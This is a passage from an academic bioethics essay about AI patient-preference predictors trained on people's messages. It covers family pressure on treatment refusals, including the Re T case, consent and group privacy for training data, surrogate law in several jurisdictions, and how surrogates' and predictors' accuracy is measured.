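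The figures show that the concern is common, but Joan's doctor would tick the same box whichever story about her was true. The doctor can also tick several concerns for one patient, so the form doesn't show whether this one was decisive. Both laws require clinicians to check that the request is voluntary. If they do this well, the figures exclude patients they found to be under pressure, but still include any whose pressure nobody noticed.

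In *Beyond coercion*, Buchbinder and Berens (2024) observe that bioethicists worried about abuse of assisted-dying laws have focused on coercion and other undue influence. The percentages cannot show whether that worry is justified, because nearly all of Oregon's 46 per cent could have been concerned for their families' welfare, or many could have been afraid of their families.

### Preferences that adapt

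Joan might also give a reason that never mentions Martin. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster objected to how such a preference forms, because the fox's taste changes without his noticing, to spare him frustration. If Joan assumes nobody would ever drive her to hospital, she may come to believe that life on dialysis isn't worth living. She would then sincerely report a self-regarding preference, and a system would find no sign that her family had anything to do with it.

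Not every adjustment of this kind is a mistake. People who become ill often learn to want things they can still do, and Elster did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want less.

Martha Nussbaum was more concerned with injustice. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. She concluded that what people say they want is a poor measure of how they are doing, and proposed a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as living a life of normal length and having good health. A capability is an opportunity, so Nussbaum would want Joan to have a real chance of dialysis but could then accept her refusal.

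Serene Khader's 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* gives a more practical account. Khader is concerned with preferences that are bad for a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in bad conditions, and that she would probably change in better ones. Unlike the substantive theorists of autonomy, Khader does not infer that such a person has failed to govern herself. A woman who eats last may be keeping the goodwill of a family she depends on. Joan may similarly be giving up dialysis to keep her room. If the hospital persuaded her to start treatment without addressing the threat, she could lose her home.

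*Before we judge the preference* (Heidarifar, 2026) describes clinicians as alternating between overriding such preferences for the patient's good and accepting them at face value. Either can do serious harm. If Martin has threatened Joan and the staff accept her refusal out of respect for her autonomy, she will die because of the threat. If the staff instead doubt everyone who mentions being a burden, they will probably doubt some people more than others. A retired judge who declines dialysis so that her children can inherit the house may seem generous, while a cleaner who worries about her son's wages may get a psychiatric assessment, even though the cleaner's worry could well be more realistic. Doctors may also treat a devout woman's religion as a symptom if she thinks mothers should make sacrifices.

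Heidarifar would ask how the preference came to make sense in Joan's circumstances, whether she has realistic alternatives, and what would have to change if she has none. Heidarifar acknowledges that these questions don't lead to a single answer. Joan cannot wait for better support for carers, but a nurse could find out the same afternoon whether the hospital provides transport or whether Joan could have dialysis at home.

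### Ho's rule

In *Relational autonomy or undue pressure?* (2008), the philosopher Anita Ho noted that people sometimes presume that patients who defer to their families are under undue pressure. She argued that family involvement, and consideration of the family's interests, can be integral to a patient's agency, and that clinicians should follow a patient's expressed wishes unless there is abuse or neglect.

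This protects the cleaner and the devout woman, because neither has to prove that her concern for her family is her own. Some clinicians draw a similar line. *She's Not Ready to Give Up Yet!*, which discusses a patient whose relative seemed to dominate the decisions, argues that telling a patient "You can't give up now" does not usually take away the patient's freedom to decide otherwise. Credible threats and abuse can take that freedom away.

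However, the rule is only as good as the staff's ability to detect abuse. If Martin has threatened Joan, her expressed wish hides the threat. Families can also apply a great deal of pressure without doing anything a hospital would call abuse.

### The test in Re T

The English Court of Appeal considered pressure of this kind in *Re T* (1992). Miss T was 34 weeks pregnant when she was admitted to hospital with severe chest pain, a few days after a road accident, and doctors treated her for pneumonia. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, and the faith forbids blood transfusions. Her father rejected it. Miss T had never formally joined the faith, but she told staff that she kept some of its beliefs.

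On the Sunday, she was on oxygen and had been taking pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. After some time alone with her mother, she told a nurse "out of the blue" that she did not want a transfusion, although nobody had suggested one. That night she was alone with her mother again, in an ambulance to the maternity unit, and soon afterwards she told a midwife the same thing. She asked the doctor whether he could use something else, such as a sugar solution. He said he could, although it would carry oxygen less well, and that caesareans did not often require blood. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her.

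Miss T's baby was stillborn, and she was soon sedated and on a ventilator. Her father and boyfriend asked a court to allow a transfusion. The trial judge found that her mother had influenced her decision to refuse blood but had not destroyed her will. He allowed the transfusion because he thought Miss T had never considered an emergency in which she might die without blood, so her refusal did not cover one.

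The Court of Appeal upheld the result, but two of its three judges thought there was abundant evidence that the mother's influence had invalidated the refusal. Lord Donaldson said that relatives may persuade a patient as strongly as they like, as long as the decision remains hers. He said doctors should ask whether she means what she says, or is saying it for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself. They should consider how tired, ill or depressed she is, and who has been persuading her. Parents and spouses can be particularly influential, especially when they appeal to religion.

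Lord Justice Staughton wrote that influence invalidates a refusal when it leads a patient away from her own wishes "to an extent that the law regards as undue", and said he could offer no more precise test. This test is circular and leaves much to judgment. The trial judge heard the witnesses and found no undue influence, but two appeal judges drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Because the mother never gave evidence, they had to infer her influence largely from the timing of the refusals. The doctor also changed his account, first telling the trial judge that Miss T had not been fully rational, then saying two days later that she had been capable of understanding the form.

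Lord Donaldson also held that courts should resolve doubts in favour of preserving life. That is reasonable when a mistake could kill someone, but it means courts look harder at pressure to refuse treatment than at pressure to accept it. If a daughter nags her exhausted father into more chemotherapy, a court is unlikely to review his decision.

### Applying both tests to Joan

Read literally, the phrase "to satisfy someone else" would disqualify every patient who makes a sacrifice. If Joan refuses dialysis because Martin would lose his job if she had it, she is acting for his sake, whether or not he wants her to refuse. But if she refuses because he wants her to and she is afraid to disappoint him, the decision may be his.

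| Why Joan refuses | Follow her wish unless there is abuse | Has someone overborne her will? | If the hospital provides a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love for Martin | Follow it | No | She will probably accept dialysis |
| Fear that he will resent her | Follow it | Unclear, since he has done nothing | She may accept it |
| A lifelong habit of putting men first | Follow it | Probably not, since nobody is pressing her now | She may still refuse |
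| Martin's threat | Do not rely on it | Yes | It depends on whether he withdraws the threat |

The tests give the same result in most of these cases, but would probably have given different results for Miss T. Nothing in the judgments suggests that her mother abused or neglected her, so under Ho's rule the mother's influence alone would not have justified ignoring the refusal.

One could also look for a change in the patient's values. In *Compromised Autonomy*, Blackler thinks that a patient's autonomy is compromised when relatives unduly pressure her into decisions that don't fit the values she held before. This test would have flagged Miss T, who lived with her boyfriend and had told her father that she was not a Jehovah's Witness. It would miss Joan's lifelong habit of deferring, because her refusal fits how she has always behaved. It could also raise a false alarm if Joan had always wanted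 every possible treatment and changed her mind out of love when she saw how tired Martin was. *The Patient Is Being Pressured!* (2024) describes a man whose decisions seemed contrary to his own desires, and treats the line between appropriate and coercive influence as an open question.

The trial judge's question about what Miss T's refusal covered may be more useful to a designer than the appeal judges' question about her will. Lord Donaldson gave the example of a patient whose refusal of blood applies only as long as there is an effective alternative. Joan may similarly be refusing dialysis only as long as Martin has to drive her. A nurse can ask about that without first deciding whether Martin is a bully. A system should record the condition along with the preference, because "no dialysis" could be badly misleading once Joan can no longer explain it.

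### How pressure gets into a prediction

A P4's training material could include things the patient wrote or said under pressure. Refolo and colleagues found this concern in their review, which lists pressure from family, friends and healthcare providers among the reasons patients' choices may not match their core values. Earp and colleagues quote a similar objection from Gligorov and Randall, who say that fear of reprimand and judgment often affects the preferences people express in public.

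Miss T's hospital file would have contained her statements to the nurse, the midwife and the doctor, and a signed form. A model trained on the file would therefore have a consistent refusal in its most medically relevant data. Earp and colleagues have suggested that developers could train a model more heavily on medical records than on other material, which would strengthen that pattern. The evidence on the other side included a conversation with her father, her way of life, and the fact that her mother had just been alone with her. None of this would be in the training data unless somebody had written it down.

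Earp and colleagues reply that ordinary advance care planning has the same problem. People may emphasise family or religious values when they write a directive and play down their wish for personal freedom. They are right, and a directive Joan wrote with Martin watching might be no better than a prediction. But a prediction can also make the pressure harder to see. If Martin's threats led Joan to send dozens of messages saying she would never want to trouble anyone, a P4 could turn them into a confident prediction that she would refuse dialysis. Martin could then cite the software as independent support for what he wanted.

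This also weakens a benefit that Earp and colleagues hope for, that a mismatch between the P4's prediction and a surrogate's judgment could reveal the surrogate's own motives. If Martin had shaped the messages, the prediction would match his judgment and nobody would ask him to explain himself.

The NUS prototype asks directly about the burden on others and tracks how much weight a person gives it in different situations. If Joan gave it a high weight, doctors would have reason to ask her more about Martin, but they couldn't tell from the weight alone whether she loved him or feared him.

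In *Social Coercion, Patient Preferences, and AI-Substituted Judgments*, a reply to the P4 proposal, Riddle (2024) also worried about losing the clinician. As Earp and colleagues describe his argument, an automated tool might avoid human errors such as panicking, but only if clinicians stayed out of the way, and then their own abilities would be lost too. Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 could still be worth having if clinicians remained involved, even if some benefits of automation were lost. Joan's case is a good reason to accept that loss, since a nurse may notice that Martin answers every question for her.

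A model of the whole family could also give too much influence to whoever writes the most. Suppose Martin sends 40 messages to the family's decision tool, his wife sends 5 and Joan sends 2. If the software gives every message equal weight, Martin has 85 per cent of the influence and Joan has 4 per cent. Developers could fix this by summarising each person's view and giving each summary a third of the weight. But Joan and Martin's wife might both be afraid of him and simply repeat what he told them to say. All three summaries would then express Martin's view, and he would have all the influence.

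### What safeguards would catch

The obvious safeguard is to ask Joan when her relatives are not there. In 2015, Nasir Hussain and colleagues combined several studies that tested private questioning by computer in screening for partner violence. They found that the odds of disclosing abuse were about a third higher when people answered on a computer than when an interviewer asked them face to face. That is encouraging, but disclosing abuse is different from stating a treatment preference, and Joan still has to go home to Martin. A family that controls what a patient learns about her illness, as some of those interviewed in China did, might also control whether she is alone with the software.

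Software could also compare what Joan says alone with what she says in front of her family. The separate interviews with the Bangladeshi mother and daughter show that this can uncover a disagreement, though they did not test a decision tool. If Joan's answers differed, the reason would still be unclear. Like the mother who told her friends one thing and her daughter another, she might be hiding a sacrifice or her fear. Matching answers would prove little. Miss T stood by her refusal in front of her father and her boyfriend, neither of whom shared her mother's faith, and two appeal judges still thought the refusal was not really her own.

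Asking for reasons would have helped Miss T more. Her question about sugar solutions suggested that she was unsure, and nobody asked what she would want if she would otherwise die. But a frightened patient can give loving reasons, especially if she has rehearsed them, and a shy one may struggle to give any. The software could also suggest reasons that a patient then adopts as her own. In the Singapore workshops, several participants reversed their choices after reading the program's reasons, so a system should record Joan's own answer and explanation before it offers its own.

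If Joan privately disagrees with Martin, the software could flag her dissent, but it should probably tell only a clinician, because Martin might punish her for it. This depends on the software keeping her dissent secret from Martin, and some models in Muses-Bench became worse at keeping secrets as conversations went on. A flag also cannot help someone too frightened to disagree even in private.

Apart from the research on partner violence, the evidence for these safeguards is thin, and none of it shows that they work in a preference predictor. The predictor could also become a source of pressure. A reviewer told Earp and colleagues that surrogates might feel obliged to use a P4 even if it were voluntary. In response, they propose introducing it on a small scale and measuring whether people feel pressure to defer to it. The same studies could record how patients' answers change when their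 relatives leave the room.

Probably none of these checks would detect lifelong subordination. Joan would give the same answer alone and in company, explain it calmly, and disagree with nobody. The hospital can offer her a driver, home dialysis and time to think, and make sure she knows that Martin's convenience doesn't have to come first. If she still refuses, the staff should accept her decision, even though they may never know whether she would have made the same one had she lived a different life.

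## Whose consent is needed

Joan can still tell the hospital whether software may read her messages and predict her choices. S cannot, so someone else would have to decide whether to build a P4 of her. That decision involves three separate permissions: to use her data, to train and run a model of her, and to let the model's prediction affect her treatment.

A person could give one of these permissions and refuse another. S might have let her doctors read her old emails but hated the idea of a machine answering as if it were her. Or she might have enjoyed testing a P4 while planning her care without wanting anyone to act on its answers.

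### Who would give each permission

For an individualist, all three permissions are S's to give. If she never gave them, whoever stands in for her should consider what she would have allowed, rather than simply choose what would be most useful to the family.

On the relational view, the permissions are still Ruth's to give, but her signature is weak evidence that she meant to give them, because she might sign any form her husband handed her. Staff would therefore talk to her alone, give her time, and ask again later. Her relatives would give permission for whatever they contributed, such as their memories of her, and could decline to look at the prediction.

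On the family view, the patient and her relatives would decide together whether to consult a model, since its output would only be evidence for a decision they share. It is harder to say who should decide how her data is used. Fan thinks a patient has no right to exclude her relatives from decisions about her treatment, but it doesn't follow that they may read what she wrote to a friend about her marriage. A familist could consistently leave the choice about her private letters to her.

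### The scheme for the P4

Earp and colleagues would prefer that patients give permission in advance. Patients would say whether they wanted a P4, what information it should use, and how much weight its predictions should have relative to their surrogates' views. A patient could, for example, exclude social media posts more than ten years old because they no longer reflect who she is.

The 2024 proposal lists four options for patients who were never asked for consent. A surrogate or next of kin could consent, or developers could use only public information that data protection law does not restrict. Developers could also go ahead without consent, or not go ahead at all. Earp and colleagues took no position, except that hospitals should at first follow existing law and ethical standards. In their stricter 2026 reply, they say that early use should require explicit consent, from the patient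 or a proxy, for each type of data.

Asking about each type of data separately is sensible when the patient answers for herself, but riskier when a relative answers for her. S's husband could approve the use of her messages to him and refuse the use of her messages to her mother. The prediction might then favour his view, while everyone believed it came from S's own words. A hospital could reduce this risk by having someone with no stake in the outcome choose the material. But her parents might refuse any use of her data, and the family would then be arguing about the P4 before they discussed feeding.

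Using only public data avoids reading S's private messages, but a public post is still personal data under the European Union's data protection regulation, and a hospital needs a legal basis for processing it. Public posts may also be the least candid things S wrote.

Earp and colleagues also point out that developers can run an open language model on a local computer, so that no company receives the patient's data. This protects well against strangers, but it does less for S, who may have most wanted to keep some messages from her parents, and they would be in the room when the doctors discussed the results.

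### The P4-assisted living will

In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya accept Annoni's criticism of the original P4 and propose a P4-assisted living will. A person formally consents to the use of a P4 while she can still decide, and then checks that the resulting will fits her values as they change. Clinicians could later get guidance from the model in real time. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya use the term "AI paternalism" for handing a patient's autonomy over to a P4 completely and without checks, which they think would probably be wrong.

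This would be clearly better than running a P4 without the patient's knowledge, but it combines approval of specific answers with approval of the tool. Suppose S had read 20 predictions about 20 situations, corrected three and signed the result. Each of the 20 answers would then be her decision, much as if she had written a directive. If she later fell into a situation that none of them covered, the model would have to produce a new answer. That answer would still be a prediction, because she had approved the tool's use but never seen the answer. Doctors should be able to tell which kind of answer they are reading.

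Real-time guidance makes the distinction more important, because it is most useful in situations the patient never considered. Her approval could also go out of date if the developer replaced the underlying language model a year later, because the new version might answer the original 20 questions differently. The safest rule would be to keep the signed answers fixed and ask her to test the new version before anyone relied on it.

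### Other people's words and secrets

A patient's consent, however broad, covers only that patient. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 quoting an old email that John wrote to his friend Jack about Jack's father's stroke. The email is evidence about John, but quoting it would also reveal the father's illness to John's relatives and doctors, and neither Jack nor his father agreed to that.

Consent is harder to settle for conversations. Half of S's messages to her husband are replies to his. If he refuses permission for his messages, developers could train the model on hers alone, but a reply like "yes, I'd hate that" is useless without the question it answers. Messages about illness and death are especially likely to concern someone else, because a relative's or friend's illness usually prompted the conversation.

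Requiring consent from everyone who wrote to S or whom she mentioned would be close to impossible, and it would let a former boyfriend block a tool that she had chosen. The argument for treating her consent as enough is that people who write to a friend accept that she may show the letter to someone. This is reasonable for one letter shown to one doctor, but less convincing for ten years of letters processed by software that none of the writers had heard of.

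A workable compromise would treat training on a message differently from showing it to people. A hospital could let a local model learn from S's side of a conversation with her permission alone, remove names and medical details about other people where it can, and ask Jack before quoting anything about his father. The drawback is that Marchegiani wants families to read the original passages in context, and the context is often what exposes someone else.

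Data protection law gives only partial guidance. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, John's email is personal data about all three men. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities. This exemption might cover a relative running a model at home on a laptop, but probably not a hospital using the same model to plan treatment.

### Groups and communities

Information that some members of a group provide can also affect members who provided none. Suppose 500 members of a small religious minority consent to answer a PPP survey, and most say they would refuse tube feeding. A hospital could then predict that S, who belongs to the same minority, would refuse it too, even if she had thrown the survey away. In 2014 Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this the tyranny of the minority, because the few who disclose information let others draw conclusions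 about the many who do not.

Group privacy is a group's interest in controlling what others learn about it and how they use that information, even when nobody can identify a single member. If a hospital learned that a minority group tended to want less treatment, its staff might offer members of that group less. Some of the American surrogates Howard and colleagues interviewed already feared this.

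From 1990, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, and many understood that it was for research on diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the people's ancient migrations. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai account of their origins. The university reached a settlement with them in 2010. Clearer consent forms would have helped the donors, but a finding about where the Havasupai came from concerned every member, including those who gave no blood.

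The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this kind of case. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over how others collect and use it. Those who work with the data are responsible for showing how they support the people it describes. The rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples should be the main concern at every stage, from collection to reuse.

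If a university wanted to survey an Indigenous people to build a patient preference predictor (PPP), the people's governing body could decide whether the survey went ahead, who kept the results, and whether outside hospitals could use membership in the people as a predictor. Each member would then decide whether to take part, and whether anyone could use the PPP in her own care. The survey would need both permissions. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on research ethics, similarly lets researchers consult community leaders where appropriate, but they may not enrol a person who can consent unless she freely agrees.

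The governing body's refusal would stop the survey even if some members wanted it, because the results would describe all of them. The refusal is a much weaker reason to stop one member from having a P4 trained on her own emails, because that P4 would reveal little about people she had not written about.

Community approval only works for groups that can make collective decisions. Most PPP categories, such as married women in their twenties, have no council to ask. They instead need rules on how predictions can be used, such as a ban on using them to set budgets or decide which treatments to offer.

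### Whether a system can infer permission

If the P4 gives a 90 per cent chance that S would have wanted her husband and parents to decide together, that prediction may not count as her permission for them to do so.

A P4's prediction that S would have agreed to its use cannot authorise that use, because somebody has to search her messages and train the model before the P4 can make the prediction. Finding evidence afterwards that she would have agreed does not change the fact that they acted without her consent.

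The prediction about her family is not circular in the same way, because her surrogate may have had proper authority to run the model. But even 90 per cent certainty that S would have given her parents a say is not permission. Giving permission is an act of choice, as Funer and Hempeler say of writing a directive, and S made no such choice.

A prediction about process can guide someone who already has authority to decide, but it should not give that authority to someone who lacks it. Emergency care is consistent with this. The law already lets doctors treat unconscious patients, and the assumption that the patient would agree only guides what they do. Similarly, if S's husband is her legal surrogate, the P4's prediction gives him a good reason to share the decision with her parents, but her parents could not take a printout of it to court and claim that S had delegated the decision to them.

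Surveys cannot substitute for the missing permission either. Refolo and colleagues report that 78.9 per cent of Wendler's 1,169 respondents would want a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 per cent would not. A hospital that presumed consent would go against the wishes of roughly one patient in seven. The survey was also about predictors in general, and people might be less willing to let software read their private messages.

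An inferred process preference may also rest on a mistake. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. If S had never heard this, a P4 trained on her messages could predict a preference based on a mistaken belief that her husband knew her wishes.

A predicted objection should carry more weight than a predicted permission. If the model predicted that S would have hated being modelled, her family could delete it and still know as much as they did before they built it. Ignoring the objection would mean using her private messages in a way she would probably have resented.

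A familist can avoid the problem by holding that the family doesn't need S's permission, real or inferred. But the family would then also be free to ignore a prediction that she wanted them kept out.

### American state law

State laws on surrogates in the United States mostly put substituted judgment first. In California, *CA Prob Code Section 4714* (Public.Law) requires a surrogate to follow the patient's instructions and other wishes "to the extent known to the surrogate". Otherwise, the surrogate must decide what is in the patient's best interest, considering the patient's personal values. Delaware's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, sets a similar order but covers wishes that are "known or reasonably ascertainable".

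That difference could matter if P4s became cheap and accurate. A Californian surrogate can act on what he already knows, but in Delaware someone could argue that a husband who declined to look at a P4 had failed to ascertain his wife's wishes. The husband could answer that software can only estimate her wishes. A court would have to decide, and until one did, families could not be sure that using a P4 was optional, as Earp and colleagues intend it to be.

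In New York, a health care agent must follow the patient's wishes, including her religious and moral beliefs, according to FindLaw. The state has also long barred an agent from deciding about tube feeding if he does not know the patient's wishes about it and cannot find them out with reasonable diligence. If S had appointed her husband under that rule, a court that accepted a P4's output as a way of finding out her wishes would be using a prediction to give him authority he otherwise lacked.

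Utah's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, offers a better way to deal with process preferences. It lets a person leave instructions on how others should make a decision and whom they should or should not consult. She can give these instructions aloud, and staff must then record them. To appoint an agent, she only has to recognise the person and understand their relationship in general terms. A woman with dementia who can no longer weigh up an operation might therefore still be able to choose her daughter to decide, so nobody would need to predict whom she would have chosen.

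Under Utah Code's *Duties of agent or default surrogate* (2025), a surrogate also has a fiduciary duty, or legal duty of loyalty, to the patient. Hardwig's principle of giving relatives' interests equal weight would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

### England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, uses the best-interests standard. According to its explanatory notes, the Act does not define "best interests", so whoever decides must consider all the relevant circumstances. In the text current to April 2026, these include the patient's past and present wishes (especially any she wrote down while she had capacity), the beliefs and values likely to influence her, and anything else she would probably consider. Concern for her husband would count if S would have taken it into account.

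In practice the result can be close to substituted judgment. In 2016 a judge allowed doctors to stop tube feeding Paul Briggs, a police officer in a minimally conscious state, because the judge was sure that Briggs would not have consented to further feeding.

Doctors must consult carers and others interested in the patient's welfare where practicable and appropriate, mainly about what the patient would have wanted. Relatives have no veto unless they hold some formal power. S's case should go to court under a 2018 Supreme Court ruling because her husband and parents disagree. A P4's output could be part of the evidence, but nobody would have to follow it.

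In England, a patient can give someone a lasting power of attorney, which covers life-sustaining treatment only if she expressly says so. An attorney who makes decisions about her care must be an individual aged 18 or over, so software cannot be one. Some philosophers have proposed giving a predictive algorithm the authority to decide when a patient has no legal surrogate, or even in place of her family. Either proposal would need new legislation in England, and probably in Utah, where an agent must also be an individual.

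### The UN disability convention

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. Safeguards must respect a person's "rights, will and preferences" and protect them from undue influence. In supported decision-making, a man with a learning disability makes his own choice, but a friend might explain the options and help him tell the doctor what he has decided.

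The committee that monitors the convention said in 2014 that states should replace substitute decision-making with this kind of support. It also said that when nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than her best interests. The committee's reading is not binding, and several governments reject it. Britain and China have ratified the convention, while the United States has only signed it.

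A P4 might contribute to a best interpretation for S, who cannot express anything, but it could do harm if staff used it for someone who can still express what he wants. Suppose a man with dementia keeps pushing away his feeding tube, and a P4 trained on his old emails predicts that he would accept it. The P4 estimates what he wanted before he lost capacity, whereas the committee's approach starts from what he is expressing now. A support worker could still use software to help him understand his options or find the words he wants.

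### China

Chinese law gives relatives a more direct role. According to China Daily's English translation of Article 1219 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, medical staff must explain surgery and other special treatment to the patient and get the patient's express consent. If this is "impossible or inappropriate", they must explain it to close relatives and get the relatives' consent. *Improving Chinese patients’ autonomy in medical decision-making through policy frameworks* interprets the relatives' role as reflecting familism. But Article 1219 gives the patient priority, so a competent woman like Mei does not need her family's agreement.

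Practice often differs. *Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors* describes doctors customarily informing relatives even when the patient can decide. Chen and Ye (2026), in *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*, blame part of this on the Code's wording, which does not define "inappropriate", and staff may apply the term to patients who are merely old or anxious. The Code also sets no explicit limit on relatives overriding a patient.

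The Code does not rank relatives either, which would matter in S's case. Chen and Ye describe two scholarly proposals. One follows the order of inheritance and puts spouses, children and parents together in the first group, so her husband and parents would be deadlocked. The other follows the order of guardianship, which puts spouses first, so her husband would decide.

### Rules for predictors

None of these laws mentions preference predictors, and no regulator appears to have issued rules specifically for them. In 2025 Refolo and colleagues were still calling for research on their legal implications. General rules on medical records, personal data and medical devices would still apply where relevant. For example, a hospital that disclosed a patient's records to a P4 company without her consent could be liable under Article 1226 of the Chinese code.

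### What a consent record would contain

A hospital that wanted to use a predictor would need to record who had permitted what. What it recorded would depend on whose consent it considered necessary.

| | Individual | Relational | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The patient | The patient, after talking to people she chooses and to staff alone; relatives sign for what they contribute | The patient and her main relatives |
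| Data | The sources she allows | Also which passages concern other people, and any objections from them | Sources the family agrees on, with her private messages left to her |
| Model | Who may run it, and until when | Also who should be present | Who keeps it for the family |
| Output | How much weight it has | How and when everyone will discuss it | Evidence for the family's meeting |
| She changes her mind | The new instruction replaces the old one | The same, and staff ask what changed | The family meets again, but she can withdraw her messages at once |
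| A relative refuses | The refusal covers only the relative's own material | The same, and the relative need not see the prediction | The refusal can block use until the family agrees or an outsider steps in |

A case in Yulin, in northern China, shows why a change of mind has to take effect quickly. In 2017 a 26-year-old woman in labour asked repeatedly for a caesarean. According to Chen and Ye, the hospital had earlier required her to sign a form transferring her decisions to her husband, and her family declined the operation. She fell to her death from a window of the labour ward. Her husband publicly gave a different account of who had refused. Whichever account is right, she was conscious and asking for a caesarean, so staff should not have relied on the form.

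Withdrawing data is harder than withdrawing an instruction. If S's mother withdrew permission to use her letters after training, deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned from them. The developers would normally have to retrain the model without the letters. The record should list the sources used to train each version, so that staff know which versions to stop using.

The entries for S's permission in her own record would be blank. If her husband consents on her behalf, the hospital should record his consent and her parents' objection. It should not fill in the blanks with the P4's prediction of what she would have signed.

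## How such systems are tested

S's husband and parents could reasonably ask how often a P4 is right before they let it influence her treatment, but they could not check its predictions about S. She left no record that settles what she wanted, and she cannot tell them now. If her doctors stop the feeding, she will die without telling anyone whether they were right. Even a patient who recovers may answer differently than she would have before, because a serious illness can change what people value. As Earp and colleagues explain, every method of working out what S wanted has this problem, including asking her husband.

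### The standard test

Researchers test predictions on people who can still make their own medical decisions. They ask each person what treatment she would want in hypothetical situations. Someone who knows her, or a computer program, then predicts her answers without seeing them. Accuracy is the percentage of predictions that match her answers.

The usual human baseline comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues. It pooled 16 studies, in which 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs gave 19,526 paired answers about 151 scenarios. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, such conversations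 seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know.

Some of the errors may come from the wording of the questions. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a scenario from an earlier study about someone who has been in a coma for a few months after a stroke and is "unlikely" to come out of it. Suppose a patient must say whether she would want doctors to revive her if her heart stopped in that state, and her husband must predict her answer. If she takes "unlikely" to mean one chance in three and he takes it to mean one in a thousand, they may give different answers even though he knows her values perfectly. The test would count this as a mistake about her wishes. Shalowitz and colleagues also suspect that the tests overstate surrogates' accuracy, because surrogates may find it harder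 to follow the medical facts and think clearly in a real crisis.

### What counts as chance

In *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, Balch, Chatham and colleagues (2024) say that decisions by estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates are often no better than chance. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* puts the typical accuracy of caregivers at 50 per cent. These claims are hard to reconcile with the pooled figure of 68 per cent, but much depends on how accurately someone could guess without knowing anything about the patient.

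A coin toss is right half the time when there are two options. But people's answers often lean heavily one way. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey in which 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stranger who predicted that everyone would refuse would be right 75 per cent of the time. Surrogates who predicted refusal for three patients in four, but picked those patients at random, would be right 62.5 per cent of the time:

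0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

If surrogates scored 68 per cent on that question, they would be only about 15 per cent of the way from random guessing to perfect accuracy, a measure called Cohen's kappa: (68 − 62.5) ÷ (100 − 62.5) ≈ 0.15. On a question that divided patients evenly, the same score would be 36 per cent of the way. The pooled figure therefore does not show how much surrogates know about the individual.

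Shalowitz and colleagues tried predicting patients' answers with a single rule: patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. Both figures are above surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy across all scenarios, probably because the scenarios with enough data for the comparison were easier to predict.

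This result challenges the argument for relying on surrogates because they know the patient best. But methods with the same overall accuracy can be wrong about different people. The rule gives everyone in the same condition the same answer, so it would always be wrong about a patient who wanted to be kept alive in a coma, even if her parents might have predicted her wish correctly.

### Predictors that researchers have tested

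Starke, Jox and colleagues built a predictor in the same tradition as that rule, but it uses many more facts. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes how they trained it on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether a person would want resuscitation. Its mean accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent was higher than that of partners in the sample.

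The predictor's developers call it a PPP, while Earp and colleagues call it "P4-like". PPP seems more accurate, because the predictor finds patterns across a population and applies them to a person's survey answers. It did not learn from anyone's emails or conversations. Its success is therefore encouraging for the PPP, but it is little evidence of whether a language model can find S's values in her messages.

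In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) used Swiss data from the same European survey and found that people who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A test could therefore count a prediction as correct even if the patient would have changed her choice after a doctor corrected her estimate.

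Language models have done about as well in a test with simulated patients. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used 50 of them, based on real patients' choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects, and cost. GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5 per cent of their choices. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 per cent with 5 sample answers to 64 per cent with 10, then levelled off. Simulated patients may be more consistent than real ones, so these figures could be too high.

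*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn real individuals' moral views about allocating organs. Giving the models 20 of a person's decisions as examples hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82 per cent accuracy when people had to choose one patient or the other, so the examples evidently contained enough information, but the language models did not use it well.

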